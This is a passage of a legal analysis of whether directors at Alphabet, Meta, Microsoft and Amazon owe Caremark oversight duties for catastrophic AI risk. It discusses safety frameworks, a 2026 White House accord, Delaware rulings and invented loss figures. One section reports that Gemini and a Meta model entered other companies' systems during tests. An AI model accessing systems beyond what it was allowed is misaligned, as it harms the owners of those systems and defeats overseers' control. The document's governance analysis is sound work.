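The group still matters, because Alphabet's segments depend to some extent on the same models, just as Boeing's depended on much of the same engineering. Gemini is part of Google's search engine and cloud services, and the Gemini app has a billion users. A serious fault in a model could affect all of these at once. It would matter much less to some of the Other Bets, which include internet access and healthcare companies, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*.

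#### What the board must have noticed

The spending has also changed how Alphabet finances itself. In the first half of 2025 it spent $28.3 billion buying back shares. In the first half of 2026 it bought back none, raised almost $50 billion by issuing stock, and more than doubled its long-term debt to $98.2 billion. CNA reports that heavy AI investment has made Alphabet and Meta more reliant on borrowing.

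Directors who oversaw these changes and a spending plan of about $200 billion could hardly claim not to have noticed AI. The accounts are good evidence that the boards knew AI was important. They are much weaker evidence that the boards knew about the danger, because directors can spend many hours on the cost of data centers without asking what harm the models running in them might help someone do.

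### What the companies say about severe harm

Microsoft warns investors in its annual report that customers or malicious actors may misuse its AI products and that its efforts to prevent this may fail. It says this could harm its reputation, business and finances, disrupt its services and draw scrutiny from regulators. The passage does not mention deaths or weapons.

These warnings are weak evidence of what directors think. Lawyers write them partly to protect the company from lawsuits over undisclosed risks, so they have reason to include too many. Corporate Board Member's *Implications of AI on Board Oversight* counted more than 80 public companies that named AI as a material risk in a single year, up from almost none in 2016. Probably few of them were building advanced models.

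According to the same article, Alphabet warned investors in 2018 that AI could raise ethical and legal problems that might hurt its brands, and Microsoft raised concerns that year about flawed algorithms and biased data. A stockholder could use these warnings to show that both companies had listed AI as a risk for years, which might matter under Laster's idea of a tipping point. But the warnings concern unfair or embarrassing software. A court would have to look at later documents to determine when the risk of mass casualties became a matter for directors.

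Safety frameworks are more useful for that purpose. All four companies have published frameworks that address the possibility that a model could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. A company that has written down how its product might contribute to a catastrophe cannot easily argue that nobody there had considered it. However, managers and researchers can write a framework without the directors reading it, so a stockholder would still want to see the board's papers.

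Holding back a product can be better evidence of a company's concern about danger than a written warning, because it costs the company sales. In October 2026, Alphabet announced a model called Gemini 4 Carbon and said it had advanced cybersecurity capabilities. IBTimes UK reports that the company planned to offer it at first only to trusted cyber defenders. Somebody at Alphabet evidently thought wider access might be dangerous. The restriction could also help the directors in court, since it suggests that the company has a process for catching such problems.

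Public statements about AI's commercial importance are less helpful. In *Item 1. Business*, Alphabet says it has been an "AI-first company" since 2016. The court in the McDonald's case considered the company's statements about respectful workplaces, but those were about the risk itself. "AI-first" describes what Alphabet wants to build and sell, and a company can prioritize a product without having thought much about its dangers.

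### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, notes. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. It will monitor what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and use.
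2. An internal team will check that the monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator will make its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board will oversee the work and receive reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not name a common auditor or prescribe a single testing method. Companies therefore have considerable freedom to decide how hard the tests are.

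The fourth layer closely resembles what Blue Bell's board lacked. If Alphabet and Meta set up such committees and the committees do their work, a stockholder would probably have to rely on red flags, as Boeing's stockholders did in 2026.

The accord would be more useful to her if a company signed it and then never created the committee. Breaking the promise would not in itself be illegal. But in the accord's text, reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the signatories declared the controls and audits "critical to ensuring a safe future for everyone". Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta and sits on its board, publicly called the commitment "a significant positive step". Meta's directors would find it awkward to argue afterwards that the subject was too minor for a committee.

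The companies promised more than Delaware law requires in one respect. The accord obliges the committee to "ensure" that the company fixes the problems it finds, while the law requires only that the committee try in good faith to get them fixed. A stockholder therefore could not win just by showing that a committee had fallen short of the accord.

It's also unclear whether Google's board or that of its parent, Alphabet, has to act. The sensible reading is that the committee belongs on Alphabet's board, because public stockholders elect those directors and can sue them. Alphabet's new risk and compliance committee, which it created to settle the antitrust suit, could take on the work.

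Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, but Microsoft has taken part in other voluntary safety arrangements. Along with Google and xAI, it agreed to let the federal government evaluate early versions of its AI programs before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In August 2026, Microsoft and Meta also attended a White House meeting about a voluntary system for vetting frontier models, Fortune (2026) reported. A company that offers its models for inspection presumably accepts that they could be dangerous, but neither arrangement is known to require anything of Microsoft's board.

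### The Gemini and Meta incidents

During tests in 2026, Gemini and a Meta model entered other companies' computer systems. For a stockholder, these incidents are much better red flags than an executive's general remark that AI might be dangerous, because each was a specific event that involved the company's own model and that engineers could investigate. They also fit the wording of the accord, in which companies promised to make sure their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

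How much the incidents would help the stockholder depends on what the companies did next. If Meta's managers told the board what had happened and how they would prevent a repeat, the directors would be in much the same position as Boeing's directors in 2026, who had received reports of problems along with plans to fix them. If the managers said nothing, the stockholder could ask why Meta had no procedure for telling the board that one of its models had broken into another company.

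The Walgreens ruling suggests that the later disaster would also have to resemble the warning. A model's intrusion during a test is a good reason to worry about cyberattacks and about whether the company can contain its models, but it is weak evidence that the same model could help somebody make a virus.

### Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic

Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon also own parts of other companies that build frontier models. Microsoft had a 25 percent stake in OpenAI and had committed $13 billion to it, according to Game Industry Library's summary of Microsoft's 2026 annual report. An earlier Game Industry Library summary (2026) put the stake at about 27 percent and the amount paid at $11.7 billion by the end of 2025. Microsoft has also invested in Anthropic. Constellation Research's *Microsoft Azure Q4 revenue surges 41%, tops $100 billion in annual revenue* reports that Microsoft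 gained $3.4 billion on OpenAI and $3.2 billion on Anthropic in the quarter that ended in June 2026.

Amazon and Google own stakes in Anthropic. In the first half of 2026, Alphabet's net gains across all its debt and equity securities were $135.8 billion, more than its operating income of $80.5 billion. The next quarter, it lost $8.7 billion on its stock holdings. TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* attributes the loss to SpaceX, while ABC Color cites a CNBC report that attributed it to both SpaceX and Anthropic. SpaceX has its own AI business, so Alphabet has invested in at least two rival developers.

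These amounts are material to investors, but a court would normally treat a bad investment as a business risk, as one did with Citigroup's mortgages.

The investors also rent computing power to the developers and offer the developers' models to their own cloud customers. Microsoft says in its annual report that some of its AI partners are significant Azure customers and that many compete with it. If OpenAI had a disaster, Microsoft could therefore lose part of its investment, a large customer and a supplier of one of its main products.

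### *Marchner* and misconduct at another company

A 2026 Delaware ruling limits what directors must do about wrongdoing outside their own company. B. Riley Financial, a financial services firm, put hundreds of millions of dollars into a 2023 deal to buy Franchise Group, whose businesses included The Vitamin Shoppe. Brian Kahn, who ran Franchise Group, was a friend of B. Riley's founder. A few months after the deal closed, the co-founder of Prophecy, an investment firm, pleaded guilty to a conspiracy that had hidden $294 million in losses. News reports described Kahn as a co-conspirator. Franchise Group later went bankrupt, and B. Riley wrote off about $490 million.

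On March 30, 2026, in *Marchner v. Riley*, Will dismissed a stockholder's suit alleging that the directors had ignored warnings about Kahn and about Franchise Group's finances. The information-systems claim failed because the board had an active audit committee. The alleged warnings included falling profit forecasts and downgraded debt, which she regarded as ordinary business risks. She also noted that the board had hired two law firms, one after the other, to investigate once the fraud came to light.

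Will then identified a more basic problem, which was that the fraud had taken place at Prophecy, a firm not affiliated with B. Riley. The duty of oversight concerns a company's own compliance with the law, so, she wrote, the directors "had no duty to monitor the internal compliance of a separate company." Sultanian (2026), in *Sidley Discusses Limits to Caremark Claims*, interprets this to mean that directors have no such duty even when their company has close financial ties to the outside company.

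That reading may go a little too far. B. Riley had invested in Franchise Group, and the fraud did not happen even there, so Prophecy was two steps away from B. Riley. Microsoft, by contrast, has a direct stake in OpenAI. Will also gave other reasons that would have defeated the suit, so she did not need to decide how far the principle extends. The ruling also does not bind the Washington courts that might hear a case about Microsoft.

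Will also distinguished an earlier case in which a board had allegedly failed to monitor a deal between the company and related parties. She described B. Riley's purchase as an arm's-length deal with a third party. A stockholder might argue that contracts between a developer and one of its largest investors need closer attention than an arm's-length deal. But the stockholder would have to show that insiders on Microsoft's side had a conflict of interest, and extensive business between the two companies would not be enough to show that.

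### An investor that also sells the models

Suppose the ferry company buys a quarter of another ferry line. One of the other line's boats sinks because nobody inspected its hull, and the stake becomes worthless. The ferry company has lost money, but it has not broken the inspection law. Under *Marchner*, its directors had no duty to find out whether the other line was inspecting its own boats.

Now suppose the ferry company also rents a dock to the other line and sells seats on that line's boats under its own name. The law may impose duties on whoever runs a dock or sells tickets. If the ferry company breaches one of those duties, the violation is its own, and its directors cannot excuse themselves on the ground that another company owned the boat.

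Microsoft's position would similarly depend on how the person who misused a model got access to it. If a terrorist used OpenAI's own website, most of Microsoft's loss might come from its investment, and *Marchner* would give the directors a strong defense. If he used the same model inside a Microsoft product, the suit would be about Microsoft's safeguards, its promises to customers and its response to any signs of misuse, which are all internal matters. The same would be true of Amazon or Google if it sold him the Anthropic model he used.

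Hosting is harder to classify because a company that rents out computers may not know much about what a customer's model is doing on them. But if its own security staff told the board that a customer's model was attacking other companies from its data centers, the directors could no longer treat the problem as another company's business. In *Marchner*, by contrast, nothing suggested that the board knew about Prophecy's fraud before it approved the deal.

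Even a stockholder who overcomes *Marchner* has to find a law that the reseller broke. California's Act mainly regulates whoever trained the model, so OpenAI, not Microsoft, has to publish and follow a framework for OpenAI's models. Microsoft would have the same duty for any frontier model it trained itself. A 25 percent stake probably doesn't make OpenAI and Microsoft affiliates under the Act, and affiliation would mainly affect whether OpenAI counted as a large developer. For a model that Microsoft only resells, the stockholder would need to find a different violation, such as a misleading statement to customers about safety. A company that buys its models from others may therefore face less risk of an oversight suit than one that builds them, even if their products are equally dangerous.

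Microsoft says in its annual report that it has "limited ability to control or influence" third parties it has arrangements with. Its directors could cite this to argue that they had no power to supervise OpenAI's training. A stockholder could answer that a board with little control over a supplier has more reason to ask what its own company checks. An ice cream maker may be unable to inspect every dairy that sells it milk, but it can test the milk before using it. Microsoft can likewise test an OpenAI model before putting it in a product, and its directors can ask to see the results.

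## The arguments for and against mission-critical status

No known ruling decides whether catastrophic AI risk is mission critical at any company. Coleman, King and Janvier (2026), in *Operational AI Washing*, noted in June that no final Delaware decision had applied the duty of oversight to failures of AI governance of any kind. They expect judges to apply *Marchand* and *Boeing* to AI "without modification" when a case arrives. For a diversified company, the argument that the risk is mission critical would go like this:

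1. Whether a risk is central to a company depends on the kind and scale of the harm as well as on the responsible unit's share of revenue.
2. An AI catastrophe could damage the whole company, not only the unit that built the model.
3. The company itself treats frontier AI as central.
4. Binding law now governs the risk.
5. So the company's board must have a reporting system for it.

The closest published argument for mission-critical status is Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine*, a post about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system changes its own code or training so that each version is better at improving the next. It focuses on the risk that companies will lose control of such systems, which is only part of catastrophic AI risk, and it acknowledges that no court has yet accepted the argument.

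### Premise 1: harm counts as well as revenue

Drug safety was mission critical at AmerisourceBergen, but contraband cigarettes were not at FedEx. The subsidiary that filled syringes and the cigarette deliveries were both small parts of large companies, so size alone cannot explain the difference. The kind of harm explains part of it, since an unsterile injection can kill a cancer patient, while the cigarette deliveries mainly cost New York tax revenue.

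But nearly every large company sells something that could kill people, and courts do not expect a hardware chain's directors to set up a reporting system for ladder safety. Patrick Meson, a lawyer at a New York investment bank, writes that the test is whether an AI system bears on a risk at the core of the company's business or legal obligations, "not merely whether the system could produce a harmful output". Shapira, in *Mission Critical ESG and the Scope of Director Oversight Duties*, likewise asks whether a risk is critical to the company's success. Directors also have wide discretion over how they spend their time, and could say that a unit with 5 percent of revenue deserved about 5 percent of their attention.

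This does not refute the premise, which is only that harm counts, not that it is enough. Scale matters partly because it limits what a board can learn from experience. If a ladder collapses, the hardware chain can withdraw the design before many people get hurt, so its directors can reasonably leave the subject to managers until a pattern of accidents appears. A board could not reasonably wait for a pattern of pandemics. Still, a judge would want to know how the harm connects to the company's business, and a large number of possible deaths does not establish that connection.

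### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion (all figures here are invented). Its AI laboratory brings in 5 percent of revenue, and the laboratory's worst failure would cost 40 percent of the company's value, or $400 billion. Its furniture stores bring in 30 percent of revenue, and their worst failure, a recall of flammable sofas, would cost 2 percent of the company's value, or $20 billion.

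The stores bring in six times as much revenue as the laboratory, but the laboratory's worst possible loss is twenty times as large as theirs, so which is more important depends on the measure.

Probability can reverse the order again. Suppose the sofa recall has a 1 in 10 chance of happening in any year. Multiplying the loss by its chance gives an expected loss of $2 billion a year. The laboratory's expected loss depends on a probability that nobody knows well:

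| Yearly chance of an AI catastrophe | Expected yearly loss from the laboratory | Compared with the stores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | $40 million | One-fiftieth |
| 1 in 1,000 | $400 million | One-fifth |
| 1 in 200 | $2 billion | The same |
| 1 in 50 | $8 billion | Four times as much |

Directors who believed the first row of the table could put sofas ahead of AI in good faith, but that belief would not explain why they never asked about AI. If testing the models and reporting the results to the board costs $5 million a year and prevents one catastrophe in ten, it pays for itself as long as the yearly chance of a catastrophe is at least 1 in 8,000. Without any reports, a board also has little basis for deciding which row is right.

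A court would judge the directors' good faith, not the quality of their estimates, so it would not do this arithmetic. A board that asked for an estimate, was told "1 in 10,000" and moved on would be fairly safe from liability, even if the estimate turned out to be badly wrong.

### Premise 2: the whole company could suffer

The obvious problem here is that people disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. According to Mondaq's *Delaware Court Reaffirms Deference To Directors In Risk Management Cases*, Zurn wrote in the 2026 Boeing ruling that directors are not liable "merely because a generalized risk materialized". The risk that AI might do something terrible is about as general as a risk can be. Shapira adds that hindsight is especially dangerous when judges examine how a board handled non-legal risks. After a catastrophe, most people will find it hard to believe that it ever looked unlikely.

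Those points protect a board that had a system but misjudged the danger. They help much less if the board had no system, because the stockholder is then complaining about what the directors failed to do before the disaster. She needs to show that directors acting in good faith would have wanted to hear about the possibility of a catastrophe, but she doesn't need to prove that one was likely.

The objection that most of the losses would fall on outsiders is harder to answer. Suppose a model from the invented company's laboratory helps to start a pandemic, but the company escapes most legal liability and keeps its customers, so it loses 4 percent of its value instead of 40. At a yearly chance of 1 in 200, the expected loss falls from $2 billion to $200 million, a tenth of the figure for the stores, although just as many people die. Shapira reports that studies have repeatedly found negligible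 reputational damage to companies that harm the environment. A pandemic would also mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the company.

Contracts would not necessarily protect the developer. Meson cites a market analysis in which 88 percent of AI vendors capped their liability at the monthly subscription fee. Such a cap binds the customer who agreed to it, but not a stranger who catches the virus. It is uncertain whether that stranger could make the developer pay for a criminal's misuse of its model.

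Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* gives another reason an AI disaster could threaten the whole company. If ten product lines depend on one self-improving system, a failure spreads to all ten at once, so a diversified company has more to lose than a company with one product. This argument is stronger for malfunctions, such as a faulty update to Gemini, than for misuse, because Gemini could help a terrorist while still giving other users good search results.

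Misuse could have the same effect if the authorities intervened. After two crashes, regulators grounded the entire 737 MAX fleet, including planes that had never had a problem. If a government ordered Google to withdraw Gemini after an attack, every product that relied on it would lose it on the same day. The premise is therefore strongest for a company that has put one family of models into most of its products, and weaker for one that could switch to another supplier's model within weeks.

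### Premise 3: the company treats AI as central

Shapira thinks a court could accept a company's own statement, in its annual report, that a subject is a major risk. When AmerisourceBergen's directors said they had not known about violations at the subsidiary, the court held it against them that they had signed an annual report mentioning a Justice Department subpoena on the matter.

Lawyers for the four companies would answer that most large companies now talk about AI. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Boards Need to Step Up on AI* (2026), the share of large American public companies that disclosed AI as a material risk rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 83 percent in 2025. If such a disclosure made AI mission critical, it would be mission critical at most large companies, including many that use it only to answer customers' emails. Promotional phrases such as "AI-first" are even weaker evidence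 that AI is mission critical.

However, a company that dismisses its own statements as marketing takes a risk. Coleman and colleagues warn that overstating AI capabilities can lead to securities and derivative suits. If Alphabet's lawyers defended an oversight suit by saying that the company had exaggerated how much it depended on AI, investors who had believed the exaggeration could quote that defense in a separate suit.

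The better evidence that the risk is mission critical is specific and concerns the danger itself, such as a safety framework or a decision to withhold a model from most customers. Alphabet and Meta also signed the White House accord, which a stockholder could use against their boards. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign it, so a stockholder would have less evidence against theirs.

### Premise 4: binding law governs the risk

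Mondaq's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* explains that the 2026 Boeing ruling distinguishes business risks, where directors can use their judgment, from clear legal obligations, which they must obey. California's SB 53 moves part of catastrophic AI risk into the second group. Stanford Law School's post accordingly advises companies' lawyers to present the control of self-improving AI to the board as a compliance and safety matter, because a stockholder will find it harder to prove bad faith if the directors treated the issue as a business risk.

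But a company can comply with SB 53 without being safe. Amazon's board could hear every quarter for years that the company has published its framework, sent its risk assessments to the state and reported every incident on time, and still not learn whether a model can help an amateur make a virus. If the legal duties are the only reason the risk counts as mission critical, the directors might satisfy Delaware law by monitoring only whether the company complies with those duties.

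The companies could defend this result with an argument from a Legal 500 article about environmental and social risks. Under that argument, the business judgment rule, rather than the duty of oversight, should govern how boards handle such business risks. Applied to AI, this would leave directors free to decide how much danger to accept wherever the statute is silent.

The gap is narrower if the framework contains specific commitments. If the company commits to having outside biologists test each model, the board cannot monitor compliance without hearing about the tests. The first Boeing ruling also helps the stockholder, because Zurn asked what the directors had done about safety even though the FAA had certified the 737 MAX. But neither Boeing ruling closes the gap if the framework is vague.

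Directors may also receive signs that the tests themselves don't work. Matera (2026), writing in *Algorithmic Oversight* about companies that use AI to detect problems such as fraud, calls these signs "second-order red flags". His examples include alert rates that stay suspiciously stable and results that conflict with reports from regulators or whistleblowers. For a frontier developer, the equivalent might be a model that passes every internal safety test while outside researchers keep getting dangerous answers from it. A board that knew this and kept relying on the tests would be in a worse position than one that had heard only good news.

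Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, proposed that developers have an internal audit team, independent of senior managers, to tell the board whether the company's risk controls work. He pointed out that dangerous abilities can appear in a model unpredictably and go undetected. He recommended the team as good governance and did not claim that Delaware law requires one.

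### Premise 5: the board must have a reporting system

If every risk that is deadly, regulated and costly is mission critical, Amazon may have many such risks, because it sells groceries, runs warehouses full of machinery and stores other companies' data. Its directors could reasonably fear that each new mission-critical risk would take attention from the others.

Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!* recommends that managers list every use of AI and rank it by risk, regulation and importance to the business, so that the board gives its most structured attention to high-risk and mission-critical uses. A board could rank all its hazards in the same way. A committee that hears about model safety every quarter and asks sensible questions has probably done enough to meet the board's duty, and it could cover warehouse safety at the same meeting.

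Even after ranking its risks, a conglomerate with many mission-critical ones might face a weaker inference of bad faith on each, at least until a warning or a government order singled one out. The inference was strong in *Marchand* because food safety stood out so clearly at Blue Bell that the board's silence was hard to explain innocently. If fifteen risks stand out at Amazon, silence about the fifteenth is much weaker evidence of what the directors were thinking.

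A stockholder may not need to show that catastrophic AI risk is mission critical. In the Marriott case, Will treated cybersecurity as a central compliance risk for companies in every sector. If obeying the new AI laws is important enough that directors acting in good faith would monitor it, a board with no reporting system could face an information-systems claim even if a judge rejected the first three premises. Those premises would make bad faith easier to infer, but the link between the risk and the board's duty depends mostly on binding law.

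### What lawyers and scholars have argued

Most published writing on AI and the duty of oversight is about companies that use AI, not about catastrophes. Matera's *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026) argues that AI becomes critical when a company depends on it to obey the law, as a bank does if software screens its customers for money laundering. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likens the board of a company that increasingly runs its operations through AI agents to Blue Bell's board, if the agents' risks are central and no system reports them. Bafus, Bell and Grasso write in *AI in the Boardroom* that directors must monitor AI "particularly when" it is a mission-critical risk, but they don't explain when it is one.

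A judge could accept all of this and still reject the argument about catastrophe. The bank in Matera's example already had a legal duty to look for money laundering, and it uses the software to perform that duty. The risk for a frontier developer is that its product might help an outsider kill other people. Coleman and colleagues' list of AI risks for boards covers bias, data and privacy, unreliable output and exaggerated claims, but not mass casualties.

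The Safra Center for Ethics, which suggested that AI might be the extreme case the SolarWinds judge had in mind, gives a more useful list of situations in which an oversight claim about AI might succeed. These include AI being the essence of the company's business, a central component of its operations, or a supporting tool in a high-risk area. Even routine use might qualify if it led to foreseeable harm. A stand-alone AI laboratory fits the first description and Alphabet probably fits the second, but the list doesn't specify how central a component has to be.

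Writing that does concern catastrophe mostly addresses other questions. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) rightly separates high-risk uses of AI from the systemic risks of frontier models, but its argument is about developers' duty of care and how they should document risks. Stanford Law School's post comes closest to the question of conglomerates. It is too lenient on directors when it says that a board has a bad-faith problem if it ignored its lawyers' explanation of SB 53, but not if nobody told it about the law. Under *Marchand*, a board that made no effort to learn about a central legal duty can have a bad-faith problem for that reason.

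No known article argues in detail that catastrophic AI risk is not mission critical at a diversified company. Board Agenda's *Avoiding AI catastrophe is beyond corporate governance* (2023) reports that Tallarita doubted whether corporate governance can prevent an AI catastrophe at all. That is a different question, because directors could have a duty to ask for safety reports even if he is right.

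The lack of opposition is weak evidence that the argument is correct, because law firms write many of these articles and worried boards buy legal advice. But the advice can change behavior before any court rules. Shapira observes that most directors learn about their duties from their lawyers' memos rather than from judicial opinions. If enough lawyers tell boards that AI is mission critical, many boards will set up reporting systems for it, and a board that does nothing will look more unusual.

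### The same model in five places

Suppose a model helps a customer make a virus that kills 60 people. The company had skipped safety tests it promised in its own framework, and its board had never asked about the safety of its models. The strength of a stockholder's case depends on where the model came from.

At a stand-alone laboratory, the model is the business, so the case looks much like *Marchand*. Such suits are becoming more realistic, because Anthropic priced shares for a public offering in November 2026, according to a headline listed by CLS Blue Sky Blog. But it is less realistic to assume that a laboratory's board never asked about the risk. According to Governance Intelligence's *OpenAI, Anthropic and governance risks*, Fried and Reiter describe directors at both companies whose task is to protect humanity, and see a "deep and potentially unmanageable tension" with investors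 who want profits. The Harvard Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence* doubts that the companies' structures are well suited to ensuring safety. Still, directors with that mission probably discuss safety often, so an information-systems claim may be hardest to bring at the kind of company where the risk is most clearly mission critical.

If the model belonged to a division of Alphabet instead, the directors could say that they were busy with advertising, antitrust and data centers, a defense that Blue Bell's directors did not have. The stockholder would answer that the problem was not limited to one division, because the same model runs in search, the cloud and the Gemini app. That answer is fairly strong, though it relies more on Alphabet's dependence on the model than on the 60 deaths.

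AmerisourceBergen suggests that Alphabet's board would still have to pay attention to the laboratory if the company put it in a separate, wholly owned corporation. But Alphabet's loss might be smaller, because victims could usually collect only from the subsidiary unless the parent had itself done something wrong. In the invented example, if the $1 trillion company had put $50 billion into its laboratory and lost all of it, the loss would be 5 percent of its value instead of 40 percent. That would weaken the second premise, even though the model would be just as dangerous.

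Meta could release the model with open weights, so that anyone could download its parameters and run it on their own computers. Meta could not then recall the model the way Blue Bell could recall its ice cream. It also could not watch how people used the copies, so its directors would have to learn almost everything useful before the release. That makes a reporting system more important, and releasing the model without one harder to excuse.

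Open weights would also help Meta's directors in some ways. A free download brings in little revenue directly, and people would probably not stop using Instagram because a stranger altered and misused a Meta model. The directors could compare the stranger to Marriott's hackers. But Marriott did not give the hackers its guests' data, so the comparison is weak if Meta released the model after skipping its own tests.

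Amazon has the best defense if it only resells the model, because the developer wrote the framework and skipped the tests. In the 2026 case about B. Riley Financial, Will wrote that the directors had no duty to monitor a separate company's compliance, so the stockholder would have to show a failure inside Amazon itself. Amazon could also stop selling the model and offer its cloud customers a different one. Under Meson's rule of thumb that greater control brings greater accountability, Amazon would be more accountable if it had chosen to retrain the model or remove its safeguards before selling it.

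### When the risk became central

Under Laster's idea of a tipping point, a board could have been right to ignore catastrophic AI risk in one year and wrong to ignore it a few years later. Giunta and Suvanto (2024), in *Board Oversight of AI*, advised boards to consider whether any AI system had become or would probably become mission critical. A board that discussed this in 2024 and recorded that none had yet done so would have good evidence that it had acted in good faith at the time, but it would need to revisit the question as its models improved.

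The 2018 AI warnings at Alphabet do not show that catastrophic AI risk was mission critical by then, because they did not concern mass casualties. The company's framework for dangerous models is a better marker of when it became so. The latest date that Alphabet could plausibly defend is January 2026, when California law began requiring large developers of frontier models to follow such a framework. Alphabet's new risk and compliance committee may already have been receiving reports by then, in which case establishing that date would be of little help to a stockholder.

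The same dates apply to Meta, though its open-weight releases would support an earlier one because Meta cannot withdraw a model once its weights are public. The board of a company in that position needs to hear about the danger before the company releases the first model that might have dangerous abilities, even if no statute is in force. By the end of September 2026, one of Meta's models had entered another company's systems and Zuckerberg had signed the accord, so Meta's directors could no longer argue that the subject was too remote to concern them.

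When catastrophic AI risk became mission critical for Amazon depends on how much of its AI it builds. For models it trains itself, January 2026 is again a sensible date, provided they are large enough for California's law to cover them. If its exposure came only from reselling Anthropic's models, the risk might not be mission critical yet, but a report that customers were using those models for attacks could quickly make it so.

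Microsoft may have passed the same point with few legal consequences. In December 2025 the Washington Court of Appeals dismissed a suit over labor practices at Starbucks and expressly declined to decide whether Washington recognizes oversight claims, according to Beresford Booth's *What Is A Caremark Claim?* (2026). The firm adds that if a company's charter protects its directors, a stockholder there may have to allege intentional or knowing misconduct, which could be harder than alleging bad faith in Delaware. If Washington courts required this, even a board's prolonged silence about a mission-critical risk might not be enough to support a claim.
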